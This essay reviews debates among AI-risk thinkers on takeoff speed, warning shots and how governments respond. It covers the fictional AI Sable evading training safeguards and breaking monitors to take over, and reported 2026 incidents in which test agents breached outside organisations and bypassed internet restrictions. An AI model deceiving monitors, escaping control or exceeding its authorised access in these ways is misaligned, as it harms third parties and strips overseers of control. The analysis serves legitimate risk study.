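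Bensinger gave abruptness a more prominent place when he summarized the basic case in April 2023. The first of his ten points was that AGI would probably outperform humans immediately or very quickly. He thought any one of several advantages could give it a decisive lead. An AI might hold thousands of mathematical structures in its working memory, run on far more hardware, or benefit from engineers deliberately improving its scientific ability, which natural selection never did for humans. AI would stay near human level "for long enough to let humanity adapt and adjust" only if none of these advantages gave it such a lead.

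This phrase implies that a long stay near human level would help, though Bensinger didn't say how much. He wrote that he would be "outright optimistic" if he learned that AGI was 200 years away, but he made no comparable statement about a gradual takeoff.

### The case that practice carries over

In his June 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, Christiano gave the main reasons for thinking a slow takeoff would help a lot. He argued that developers could keep training AI as its intelligence increased. He also expected AI to contribute substantially to research, including alignment research, well before any AI could easily overpower humanity. People could use this research because checking a result is usually much easier than producing it. These weaker systems could also demonstrate the danger convincingly and take up the easy opportunities for growth that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit.

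Two months later, eight members of DeepMind's alignment team gave their views on each of Yudkowsky's points, stressing that they did not speak for the company. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* sorted the points by how much the respondents agreed with them. The table shows some of the points relevant to takeoff, each with a comment from one respondent.

| Yudkowsky's claim | Overall response | A respondent's view |
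|---|---|---|
| 1. Human ability is no ceiling for AI | Among the most accepted | Agreed, but didn't accept that progress would therefore be discontinuous |
| 13. Many problems appear only above some level of intelligence | Among the most divisive | Researchers can look for examples in weaker systems |
| 14. Some problems appear only when the danger is real | Among the most accepted | Researchers can create similar problems before the first critical try |
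| 15. Fast gains may break many safeguards at once | Among the most divisive | Gains can be fast without being discontinuous |
| 21. Capabilities generalize further than alignment | Among the most divisive | Humans can generalize alignment, so AGI might manage it too |

The team mostly agreed that an unaligned superintelligence could easily take over, that training an AI toward a target doesn't give it that target as its own goal, and that corrigibility conflicts with the way a goal-directed system reasons. They were split on whether capabilities would increase smoothly and whether AI would become useful for alignment before it became good at deception. They also disagreed with Yudkowsky about cooperation, and several thought that agreements between laboratories might be enough to prevent disaster without a drastic pivotal act.

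One respondent rejected Yudkowsky's claim that high intelligence means a drastic change of conditions, because it relied on a sharp left turn, which seemed unlikely to them. Another asked why developers would rely on good behavior carrying over to dangerous conditions when they could train for the behavior they wanted in those conditions. One answer, from Yudkowsky's list, is that nobody can train on outputs that kill them. But this applies only to lethal outputs, and an AI working under dangerous conditions would also produce many others that people could observe and correct.

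The views of eight people at one laboratory are weak evidence about how hard alignment is, especially since anyone who expected it to be hopeless was less likely to be working there. The survey also found that people often accepted a claim as stated but disagreed about how much risk it implied, and those who ran it wished they had asked for a separate score for each. Still, the responses help show where the dispute lies. These researchers shared many of Yudkowsky's premises but not his conclusion, and one of their main disagreements with him was about how smooth progress would be.

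In a later review of the open questions, the person who ran the survey wrote that deception and manipulation so far seemed to be "lagging a bit behind usefulness for alignment", since AI could already write tests and critiques that helped researchers, though this could change. Anthropic's report that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research by August 2026 is further evidence that AI can be a useful researcher before it can take over the world. However, that figure covers AI research in general and is mostly evidence about ordinary supervised work.

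### Could weaker AIs align stronger ones?

Yudkowsky and his colleagues had two main replies to Christiano's hope. Bensinger argued in his summary that the danger comes from the difficulty of the task. If an AI could write a plan for something as ambitious as running human minds on computers, the plan would usually involve acquiring knowledge, resources and new capabilities, and eliminating threats, whatever the AI was like inside. So an AI that could solve alignment for us might already be able to kill us. Yudkowsky argued, in his point 30, that no output simple enough for people to check is powerful enough to save the world.

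Like Christiano, DeepMind's respondents disputed point 30 because they thought verifying something is easier than generating it. This is clearly true of mathematical proofs, but less clearly true of proposed methods for aligning a superintelligence, which might look convincing and fail only when somebody relies on them.

Bensinger's argument works well against a plan to hand the entire problem to AI, but less well against using AI for parts of it. An AI could find errors in papers, run experiments or suggest interpretations of a neural network without being able to invent brain emulation. A gradual takeoff would provide many such intermediate systems, and people could stop relying on one type of help when it became too dangerous or too hard to check.

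If partial help from AI doubles the speed of both alignment research and all other AI research, the dangerous system arrives in half the time, and alignment researchers have done the same amount of work by then. To get more done before then, they need AI to help them more than it helps everyone else, or they need developers to move people and computing power from other AI research to alignment. A slow takeoff makes such a shift possible but doesn't guarantee it.

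### Collier's objection to the 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case for the general public in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025). The most direct criticism of its assumptions about takeoff came from Clara Collier's review in Asterisk magazine, *More Was Possible*. Collier, who was worried about superintelligence herself, thought the book's claim that extinction is nearly inevitable depended on a fast takeoff, an assumption the book barely introduced and never defended.

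Collier starts from the book's statement that humanity gets only one shot at the real test. Engineers fail at hard one-shot projects when they can't learn beforehand, so the argument also depends on current AIs being so unlike superintelligence that studying them is useless. Most researchers in the field do their present work because they think there will be enough continuity for it to be useful. Collier noted that AI had followed fairly predictable trends, and that it had already spent plenty of time between the intelligence of a village idiot and that of Einstein, where Yudkowsky had once expected it to spend almost none.

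Yudkowsky said in response to an earlier version of the review that he didn't think his arguments depended on a fast takeoff. Collier, who reported this, disagreed.

Collier also pointed out that the argument had changed while its conclusion stayed the same. In 2006 Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write AI by hand, and he expected its values to shift suddenly and drastically as it rapidly improved itself. The book instead emphasizes that developers grow AI through training and can't choose its values precisely. Collier took this as a sign that nothing could change the authors' minds. But the change also gives Yudkowsky's denial some support, because ordinary training can produce a wrong goal without an intelligence explosion.

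In a LessWrong discussion of *More Was Possible*, one commenter observed that the book's own extinction story doesn't involve an intelligence explosion. Its fictional AI, Sable, considers improving itself but decides not to because it hasn't solved its own alignment problem. Another commenter quoted the book's online supplement, which says that thresholds "don't matter all that much, in the end" to the book's argument.

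Collier conceded part of this in the comments on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a reply to her review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. She said she had chosen the most extreme of several formulations and that it was inaccurate to say the book needed "FOOM". She still thought its story required a "pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AGI and earlier systems.

### Is Sable's escape a sudden jump?

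In the story, a company called Galvanic runs its AI, Sable, for sixteen hours overnight, using a new technique that lets Sable do much more thinking in parallel. Sable reasons in long lists of numbers instead of English, and AI tools translate only some of its reasoning into words. It realizes that it could acquire new skills, finds a way around the training that was supposed to keep it from breaking out of its data center, and takes over the world over the following months.

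Collier saw Sable as an AI that woke up with completely new abilities and desires. A defender of the book answered that she had misread it. Galvanic's engineers had already designed Sable to reason in numbers, and the book says that AI models had been caught as early as 2024 thinking about how to avoid retraining. Sable is the first one smart enough to succeed. The story includes three technical advances at once, but the defender thought there had been about as many between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o1. The defender considered the story somewhat more abrupt than the most likely future, but no more than perhaps the 80th percentile for abruptness.

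Collier asked why the lessons from earlier models wouldn't help Galvanic contain Sable if Sable only does more of what those models did. The defender replied with cases from the book in which safeguards had failed to carry over. For example, companies trained chatbots in English in late 2022 to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, but users were still getting around the training in 2024 by asking in Portuguese.

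This example shows that a safeguard can fail under new conditions without any jump in intelligence, as Soares's theory would predict. But people discovered the failure and survived to work on it, as Christiano would expect. Collier added that supervision had also worked in many cases, so the record was a reason for caution but didn't show that failure was inevitable. She thought the book reached its stronger conclusion partly through word choice, by calling the AI's abilities "deep" and the methods of controlling it "shallow" tricks.

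A more neutral commenter agreed that Collier had made a factual error about Sable's language, but thought a corrected version of her objection still worked. Later in the story, Sable develops a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and breaks the monitoring tools at the same time. The commenter suggested ways to repair the story. An update might scramble the AI's reasoning enough to defeat the monitors without making it smarter, or the company might relax its guardrails during a safety test that the AI recognizes as one. Likewise, an overseer with no sense of humor might not notice that a model had started using sarcasm.

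These repairs matter because they replace a jump in ability with a small change that has large consequences. They also make the outcome less certain, since an update may or may not blind the monitors, and a careful company could test for this before each new run.

### How much of the danger would show up early?

*Contra Collier on IABIED* answered hopes about gradual progress largely by defining the "It" of the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over the world. If people build a weaker AI that tries to take over and fails, they may learn something useful, but they still won't have experience with one strong enough to succeed.

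Collier answered that this tacitly assumes a fixed level of intelligence at which an AI can take over. She doubted that there is one, because whether an AI can take over also depends on the world it is in. The biologists she had consulted were skeptical that an AI could design the weapons in takeover stories without a long series of real experiments. She thought AIs might surpass human experts in a wide range of abilities and still be unable to defeat everyone, and that people's choices during that period would matter. She credited Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, with the related point, made in a review, that improvements in AI will have changed the world a great deal by the time anyone builds superintelligence.

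This is a good reason to think that a gradual takeoff could postpone the first critical try or make it harder for the AI to win. But much of the world's new strength would consist of other AIs. Yudkowsky's 2021 objection applies again, because those AIs are a defense only if their owners can trust them at full strength.

Collier's other main objection was to the book's confidence. She would have accepted a book arguing that superintelligence carries an unacceptably high chance of killing everyone. She thought gradual progress provided a strong argument that people *might* be safe, though she didn't claim that they would be. A book claiming that everyone dies had to refute that argument.

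An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose developers must solve ten separate problems, and failing at any one would be fatal. They have a 50 percent chance of solving each problem if they can't study it beforehand, and 95 percent if a gradual takeoff lets them study it in weaker systems.

| Problems that appear in weaker systems | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1% |
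| 5 | 2.4% |
| 9 | 32% |
| 10 | 60% |

Yudkowsky supposed in point 13 that about half of alignment problems would first appear after an AI had begun to deceive its makers. If so, a gradual takeoff in this example would multiply the odds of survival by about 25, or nearly five bits of dignity, but the chance of survival would still be only about 2 percent. Someone with this view could consistently believe that a slow takeoff would help a lot and that everyone would probably still die. If nine of the ten problems appeared before the deception began, the same takeoff would raise the chance to about one in three.

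The example treats the problems as independent, which is probably wrong. Solving nine of them might teach researchers a lot about the tenth, or the tenth might be that the AI had only pretended to be fixed. Yudkowsky was right that his argument doesn't need a leap in world output, an explosion of self-improvement or a takeoff lasting only days. But the example suggests that his estimate would stay near zero through a slow takeoff only if researchers couldn't solve a substantial share of the fatal problems by studying weaker AIs. Neither the sharp left turn post nor the story of Sable establishes how large that share is.

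By 2026 Christiano may have thought a slow takeoff, as he had defined it, less likely than not. A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* recalled a recent conversation in which Christiano gave it only a 40 percent chance, compared with the about 70 percent implied by his 2021 figure for a fast takeoff. This account is secondhand, and it doesn't necessarily mean that he had come to expect sudden jumps, because AI that grows quickly and steadily can also fall outside that definition. The number of generations of AI that people can study before the first dangerous one matters more for alignment, and several could fit into a takeoff that is too quick for world output to double over four years first.

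## Did they expect no warnings, or warnings that would be ignored?

A gradual takeoff leaves more time for a warning shot before the first critical try, and in 2022 many people who worried about AI were counting on such a warning to make companies and governments take the danger seriously. MIRI's leaders doubted that there would be a warning everyone recognized, and that people would respond well if there were. They often voiced both doubts together, but they could be right about one and wrong about the other.

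### Smoke under the door

Yudkowsky explained his doubt about warning signs in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, an essay announced in MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017). He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley gave students a questionnaire and then let smoke into the room. Five out of eight groups of three students did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for those sitting with two actors who pretended not to care.

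Yudkowsky predicted that AGI would have no equivalent of a fire alarm. Smoke is better evidence of a fire than an alarm is, since most alarms are false, but people leave the building when an alarm sounds because they know everyone else has heard it too, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He allowed that there might be plenty of evidence that AGI was coming, but he thought people would always be able to argue about what it meant, and that the only unmistakable sign would be "an actual running AGI".

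One of his reasons was that even inventors can't tell how close they are, which he repeated in 2021 to explain why he wouldn't name a year. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 percent confident that uranium couldn't sustain a chain reaction, and three years later he oversaw the pile that sustained one. Most experts know less than the people on the leading project, so they are even worse placed to judge.

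AI's successes are also ambiguous. When IBM's Deep Blue beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, people learned something about progress in AI, but mainly that a computer can play chess without anything like general intelligence. Yudkowsky expected this to happen often, because the impressive tasks that AI masters first tend to be the ones whose difficulty people most overestimated. He thought AlphaGo's methods were more general than Deep Blue's. But he didn't know whether AlphaGo's success meant that AGI would arrive in ten years, and he knew that others could explain it away.

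He added that prominent researchers had set conditions that only AGI could meet. They would believe AGI was close when they could see how to build it, when their own work stopped feeling difficult, or when a machine's intelligence still impressed them in conversation. But frontier research always feels difficult to the people doing it, because companies don't pay high salaries for work a student could finish in a week.

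At one conference Yudkowsky heard a panel of famous researchers agree that AGI was far off. He asked them for the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One chose Winograd schemas, a test of common sense in language on which the best programs scored 50 to 60 percent, and said that no program would reach 80 or 90. A paper published within about six weeks of the conference reported 70 percent. The prediction held, but Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence about what AI would do decades later wasn't based on any model of how AI progresses.

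These arguments are about whether people will ever agree that AGI is *near*, and they don't imply that AI will do no visible harm first. People could still disagree about how far off AGI was after an AI caused a terrible accident. Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting the worst problems to stay hidden came later, in points 13, 14 and 31 of his 2022 list, and they depend on AI learning to deceive. When he and Ngo discussed AGI in 2021, Soares guessed that Yudkowsky expected machines that talked like people "instead of warning shots".

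Yudkowsky wrote the essay mainly for researchers who wanted to put off alignment work until AGI looked closer. His argument against waiting is still strong even if he was wrong about the alarm. If everyone came to agree that AGI was close and that some response was right, plenty of people would already be working on that response, and those who had waited would be late.

### The law of continued failure

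Toward the end of the essay, Yudkowsky proposes a "law of continued failure" to describe how people would respond to warnings. His example is a country that protects all its bank accounts with nine-digit numbers. Such a country won't fix the problem after thieves publish a hundred million of the numbers, because a country able to react that sensibly would never have relied on them. Likewise, he expected people who gave bad reasons for ignoring AGI in 2017 to give other bad reasons later.

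In the 2021 discussion with Ngo, Yudkowsky said the simplest guess was that governments wouldn't react to AGI at all before it arrived. He gave more than a 50 percent chance that any particular government, such as the American or British one, would prepare no better for AGI than it had for pandemics before 2020 or mortgage defaults before 2007. If a government did act, he expected "a flabbergasting level of incompetence". His example was the US Food and Drug Administration, which had banned hospitals from using their own Covid tests while the official tests were giving wrong results.

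Ngo suggested a different lesson, that governments will restrict things at colossal expense when they see a risk of great harm. Yudkowsky called this absurdly optimistic and said that if it were true, governments would have agreed on a worldwide ban on risky virus research. Ngo then asked what could have led anyone to predict the lockdowns. Yudkowsky admitted that he hadn't realized they were an option and had expected the virus to spread unchecked. His view of governments fitted their failures well, but it had also led him to miss their most drastic action.

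His best example of government cooperation was the hotline between Washington and Moscow. He called it the product of a lost golden age and said that today's governments couldn't set up anything like it. But the superpowers agreed to install the hotline in 1963, less than a year after the Cuban missile crisis nearly started a nuclear war. His example was therefore a competent response to a near-miss, which we shouldn't expect if the law of continued failure is true.

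Yudkowsky also doubted that public fear would help. In a chat session that September, an anonymous participant asked about frightening the public enough to make all AGI projects difficult. Yudkowsky asked in reply what a delay of three months or two years would achieve "if we all die at the end". He thought officials were more likely to turn that fear into a demand that their own country build AGI first.

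Soares gave human competence even more weight. In *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (July 2022), he put the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90 percent and listed many separate things that had to go right for people to survive. He agreed that these weren't independent, because a world that managed one of them would probably manage others. The one thing he knew of that could overturn his whole argument was the possibility that humanity would rapidly become much more competent about AGI than it seemed to be about everything else.

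He didn't think a warning shot would make this happen. After watching the American response to Covid, he called the idea that one would wake people up "wishful thinking", because a shock leaves the world in some stranger state, seldom the one you wanted. After the 2012 US election, he had thought growing pressure from voters might push both parties in directions he liked, but the 2016 election didn't turn out that way.

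His estimate therefore depends heavily on how people would respond to a warning and hardly at all on whether one would come. A commenter complained that the list left out a warning shot followed by a huge effort to avert disaster, as well as longer timelines and a slow takeoff. Soares had considered the warning shot but dismissed it in a sentence. He argued the point more fully that October.

### The argument from virus research

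In early 2021 Soares advised people in effective altruism, the movement in which many of his readers worked, to do all they could to make governments sensible about the risks of gain-of-function research, as practice for AI. Such research makes viruses more infectious or more dangerous so that scientists can study them. In *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022), he wrote that despite their efforts they had achieved "approximately nothing".

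He thought a ban should have been easy. The public often pays for the research, and he said its only supporters were a handful of scientists who found it interesting. A pandemic had just killed tens of millions of people and cost trillions of dollars. AI companies, by contrast, stand to make enormous sums by ignoring safety, and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract. He argued that if governments couldn't ban this research, they wouldn't manage the harder problem of AI.

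Soares considered two replies. One was that AI might need only small and imprecise interventions, an argument he said he didn't really understand. The other was that sensible advisers would be more senior by the time they were needed. He had some sympathy for this but thought anyone relying on it had to explain why those advisers would be so much more effective in 2041 than they were in 2021.

Kokotajlo's objection, the most popular in the comments, was that governments are large and inconsistent, so one can fail at an easy task and succeed at a harder one. He suggested keeping perhaps a 10 percent hope that governments would act sanely on AGI, especially if there were warning shots. As an example, another commenter argued that governments had greatly slowed the spread of nuclear weapons, even though countries want those far more than anyone wants dangerous viruses.

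Others doubted that AI belongs with the successes. Kaj Sotala recalled research by Anders Sandberg that concluded, roughly, that things are easy to ban if nobody really wants them. Chemical weapons aren't very effective in modern war, and manufacturers could replace the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The superpowers had the means to stop smaller countries from building nuclear weapons, and a strong interest in doing so. Yudkowsky had noted that nuclear weapons don't produce gold right up to an unmarked point at which they destroy the world.

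I think Soares's inference survives these objections only in a weaker form.

If governments fail at something easy, that is still evidence that they will fail at something hard, but a single case is weak evidence, particularly when it is unclear how hard anyone had tried. Commenters asked which campaigns had failed, and one who had spent the pandemic in Britain came to think that influencing policy was easy and that too few people attempted it.

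Covid was also a debatable warning to governments about virus research, since it may have spread to people naturally from animals. Bensinger replied that governments were also neglecting vaccines, which protect against both natural and engineered viruses. He added that going from an early AI accident to a belief in hostile superintelligence is a much bigger step than going from a possible laboratory leak to a definite one. Habryka, another commenter, expected people to make excuses for AI accidents too, such as that the company's chief executive was evil.

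The example has since become less clear-cut. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research*, that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and suspended it elsewhere until officials wrote a new policy. The order falls far short of a worldwide ban, and it came five years after the pandemic began. Governments may eventually respond to a warning, but too slowly for AI.

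### Companies as the audience

Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, both alignment researchers, objected that Soares had the wrong audience in mind. Hubinger mainly hoped that a warning shot would change the behavior of AI companies that already worried about the risk. Shah thought it would lead to more alignment work and make it easier to persuade companies to adopt particular safety techniques. He agreed that a warning shot couldn't replace a technical solution.

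Two other commenters put numbers on the whole chain of events.

| | A warning shot happens | A useful response follows | The response prevents catastrophe | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas Larsen | Under 10% | 80% | 70% | Under 5.6% |
| Eli Lifland | 75% | 17.5% | 5% | 0.66% |

Larsen thought warning shots were unlikely but that one would have a large effect, because OpenAI would move most of its resources into alignment. Habryka offered to bet against Larsen's 80 percent estimate. Lifland thought some warning was likely, and that it might help even if it gave a misleading picture of the danger, provided people had a plan ready. He gave a 50 percent chance that they would have a good plan and a 35 percent chance that they would have enough influence to carry it out, which multiply to the 17.5 percent in the table. But he doubted that even a well-executed plan would change the outcome.

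Lifland and Larsen both called their numbers rough, but the numbers show that people can agree that warning shots offer little hope while disagreeing about nearly everything else. Lifland thought a warning was at least seven times as likely as Larsen did, but his final figure is far below Larsen's upper limit.

### What Bensinger's numbers imply

Bensinger gave MIRI's most explicit estimates in 2022, but warned that they were unstable and that his colleagues would give totally different ones. He defined a warning shot as an event in which people widely perceive AI to have caused a great deal of destruction. The event had to be about as sudden as the attacks of September 11, 2001, and at least a tenth as shocking, tragic and deadly, which implies roughly 300 deaths.

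He gave a 12 percent chance that such an event would ever happen. He gave a 6 percent chance that one would happen more than six years before AGI destroys or saves the world, and a 10 percent chance that one would happen in the last six years. These add up to more than 12 percent because such events could happen in both periods. An early warning matters most because it leaves time to respond.

The resulting gain in humanity's chance of survival is roughly

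*w* × *a* × (*s*₁ − *s*₀)

where *w* is the chance of an early warning, *a* is the chance that people respond adequately, and *s*₀ and *s*₁ are the chances of survival without and with an adequate response. With Bensinger's 6 percent for *w*, a 50 percent chance of an adequate response would add at most 3 percentage points, even if the response guaranteed survival and everyone would otherwise have died.

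The response may not help that much. In 2021 Yudkowsky said that people would be vastly safer if only two centralized actors could ever build AGI, but that even then the chance of survival wouldn't exceed 50 percent. Few responses to a warning would improve safety as much as that restriction. The table starts from an almost zero chance of survival and varies the other numbers, which are invented except for Bensinger's 6 percent and the 3 percent explained below.

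| Chance of an early warning | Chance of an adequate response | Survival after an adequate response | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 50% | 100% | 3 |
| 6% | 50% | 20% | 0.6 |
| 100% | 3% | 100% | 3 |
| 100% | 50% | 20% | 10 |
| 100% | 50% | 100% | 50 |

Even 3 percentage points is a large gain in log odds for someone who starts at a 0.1 percent chance of survival. It multiplies the odds by about 32, which is five bits of dignity.

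The 3 percent in the third row is Bensinger's own figure. He imagined a world in which AGI was due in 2050 with a 1 percent chance of going well. He gave a warning shot in 2023 an 85 percent chance of having no major effect, a 12 percent chance of making things a lot worse, and a 3 percent chance of making them a lot better. On these figures, even a guaranteed warning would add at most about 3 points to the chance of AGI going well. Like Soares, he was pessimistic mostly about how people would respond to a warning.

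Bensinger thought a scare was more likely to do harm than good, because it would make people more afraid without teaching them what to do. Regulators might slow the most careful developers more than the reckless ones. Governments might take over AI development, or decide that AI was so powerful that they should invest more in it. A rushed response might produce bad rules that were hard to change, and a public backlash might turn AI researchers against the subject of safety.

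However, his figures don't imply that people should hope to avoid a warning. If the chance of survival is only 1 percent, a warning that makes things much worse can lower it by at most 1 percentage point. A 3 percent chance of an improvement outweighs a 12 percent chance of losing that point if the improvement would raise the chance of survival above 5 percent.

Bensinger also estimated how much extra time would help. He imagined a world where alignment had gone very well and AGI was due in 2050 with a 10 percent chance of survival, and guessed that a delay to 2060 would raise that chance to 20 percent. He guessed it would rise to 55 percent if people somehow had fifteen years to work with AGI before anyone could destroy the world with it, and knew they had that long. So a warning that delayed AGI by a decade would be valuable in his view, but the most helpful one he could picture slowed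 AI by about five years.

Changing the definition changes the first two columns of the table in opposite directions. A commenter on Soares's July post wanted to reserve the term for events that killed 10 to 50 percent of working-age people, including politicians. One of the commenter's examples was an AI that disabled most of the world's computers long enough for people to start starving. Someone replied that such an event would alert people to the danger, but that none would happen until it was too late. A near-miss that kills nobody is far more likely, but also much easier to ignore.

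### After ChatGPT

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 hurt nobody, but it made fear of AI far more respectable. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm. MIRI turned toward policy partly in response to this change in opinion.

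In his 2017 essay, Yudkowsky wrote that when AGI lacked only its last piece, the heads of major AI groups would still be publishing articles about the folly of worrying that AI would destroy all life, but several such leaders now publicly share that worry. He did allow that it might become acceptable to say AGI was ten or fifteen years away, but only very soon before the end.

Yudkowsky was closer to right about the lack of agreement. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reported a median expert forecast of 2050 for AGI, using a demanding definition. Forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction site, expected the first general AI system in 2032. In 2017 Yudkowsky imagined future skeptics pointing out that no AI could write a computer science paper or hold a sensible conversation. Experts still disagree about how far away AGI is, although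 AI now routinely holds sensible conversations and *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026) describes something close to writing a computer science paper.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of an outside company. METR found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). Also in July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites.

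None of these incidents comes close to Bensinger's definition, because they didn't cause destruction on the required scale. But they were visible near-misses that came before any AI could take over the world. Unlike Yudkowsky's concealing AI, the agents didn't wait for a better opportunity. This counts against the idea that trouble would stay hidden until it was too late, although a more capable AI might hide better.

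The incidents could also be explained away, as Habryka had expected. METR thought the July attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test's scoring worked, so a skeptic could treat it as a flaw in one test. Incidents that do little damage also don't close the large gap between the harm AI does now and the harm it might do in future. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a later analysis that supports MIRI's call for a halt, attributes many people's wish for more evidence partly to that gap.

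The companies responded much as Hubinger and Shah had hoped, at least for a while. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, according to *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, August 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had stopped its riskier training for several weeks. After another agent got around internet restrictions on September 20, OpenAI announced a wider pause and said it would resume only when confident in additional safeguards. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had also shelved a model due for release in October that hadn't reliably stayed within its authorized limits.

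In 2022 a prediction market set up by one of Soares's readers gave only a 7 percent chance that a prominent event would make mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously by 2028. The market's judge may well decide that the events of July 2026 qualify. The response still falls far short of Larsen's prediction that OpenAI would move most of its resources into alignment.

The companies also kept releasing models. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra on September 3, between two of its pauses, although it was the first model OpenAI had placed at its "Critical" level for cyberattacks. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. This fits Yudkowsky's April 2022 forecast that one developer's restraint would gain little time.

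Amodei tried to address that problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed on its own only to the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with Amodei and promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI (September 2026). Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

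### Governments after the incidents

The US government has done less. By mid-September 2026, President Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president (Axios, *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*). Later that month he said the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and vowed never to "stifle" AI. This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted in 2021, except that Trump's refusal to slow down doesn't seem to come from public fear.

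On September 29 Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Its main idea is that the companies will police themselves (*Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to "self-police" AI development*, Associated Press, September 2026). The accord is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. On October 4 Trump named Jay Clayton to head a new "Super Intelligence Force", but the force is too new to judge.

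State laws are binding, but those passed before a warning aren't evidence of how governments respond to it. New York had finalized its RAISE Act by April 2026, three months before the July attack. The act regulates developers of the most advanced models and takes effect in January 2027. By contrast, a European Union law that took effect in July postponed the EU's rules for high-risk AI until December 2027 or later. Lawmakers had prepared that change before the incidents too.

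So far, Soares and Yudkowsky look more right about governments than about companies. No government has responded to the incidents by imposing a halt, or even a legal limit on training. But only three months have passed since the July attack, and the incidents did little visible damage, so this is weak evidence of what governments would do after an event that killed 300 people.

Diplomacy has produced the clearest exception to Yudkowsky's pessimism. After Trump met China's leader, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a continuing dialogue on superintelligence, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel is AI's closest equivalent to the hotline that Yudkowsky thought modern governments couldn't repeat, though he considered even the original fairly shallow cooperation.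 The two governments are due to hold their next exchange by November.
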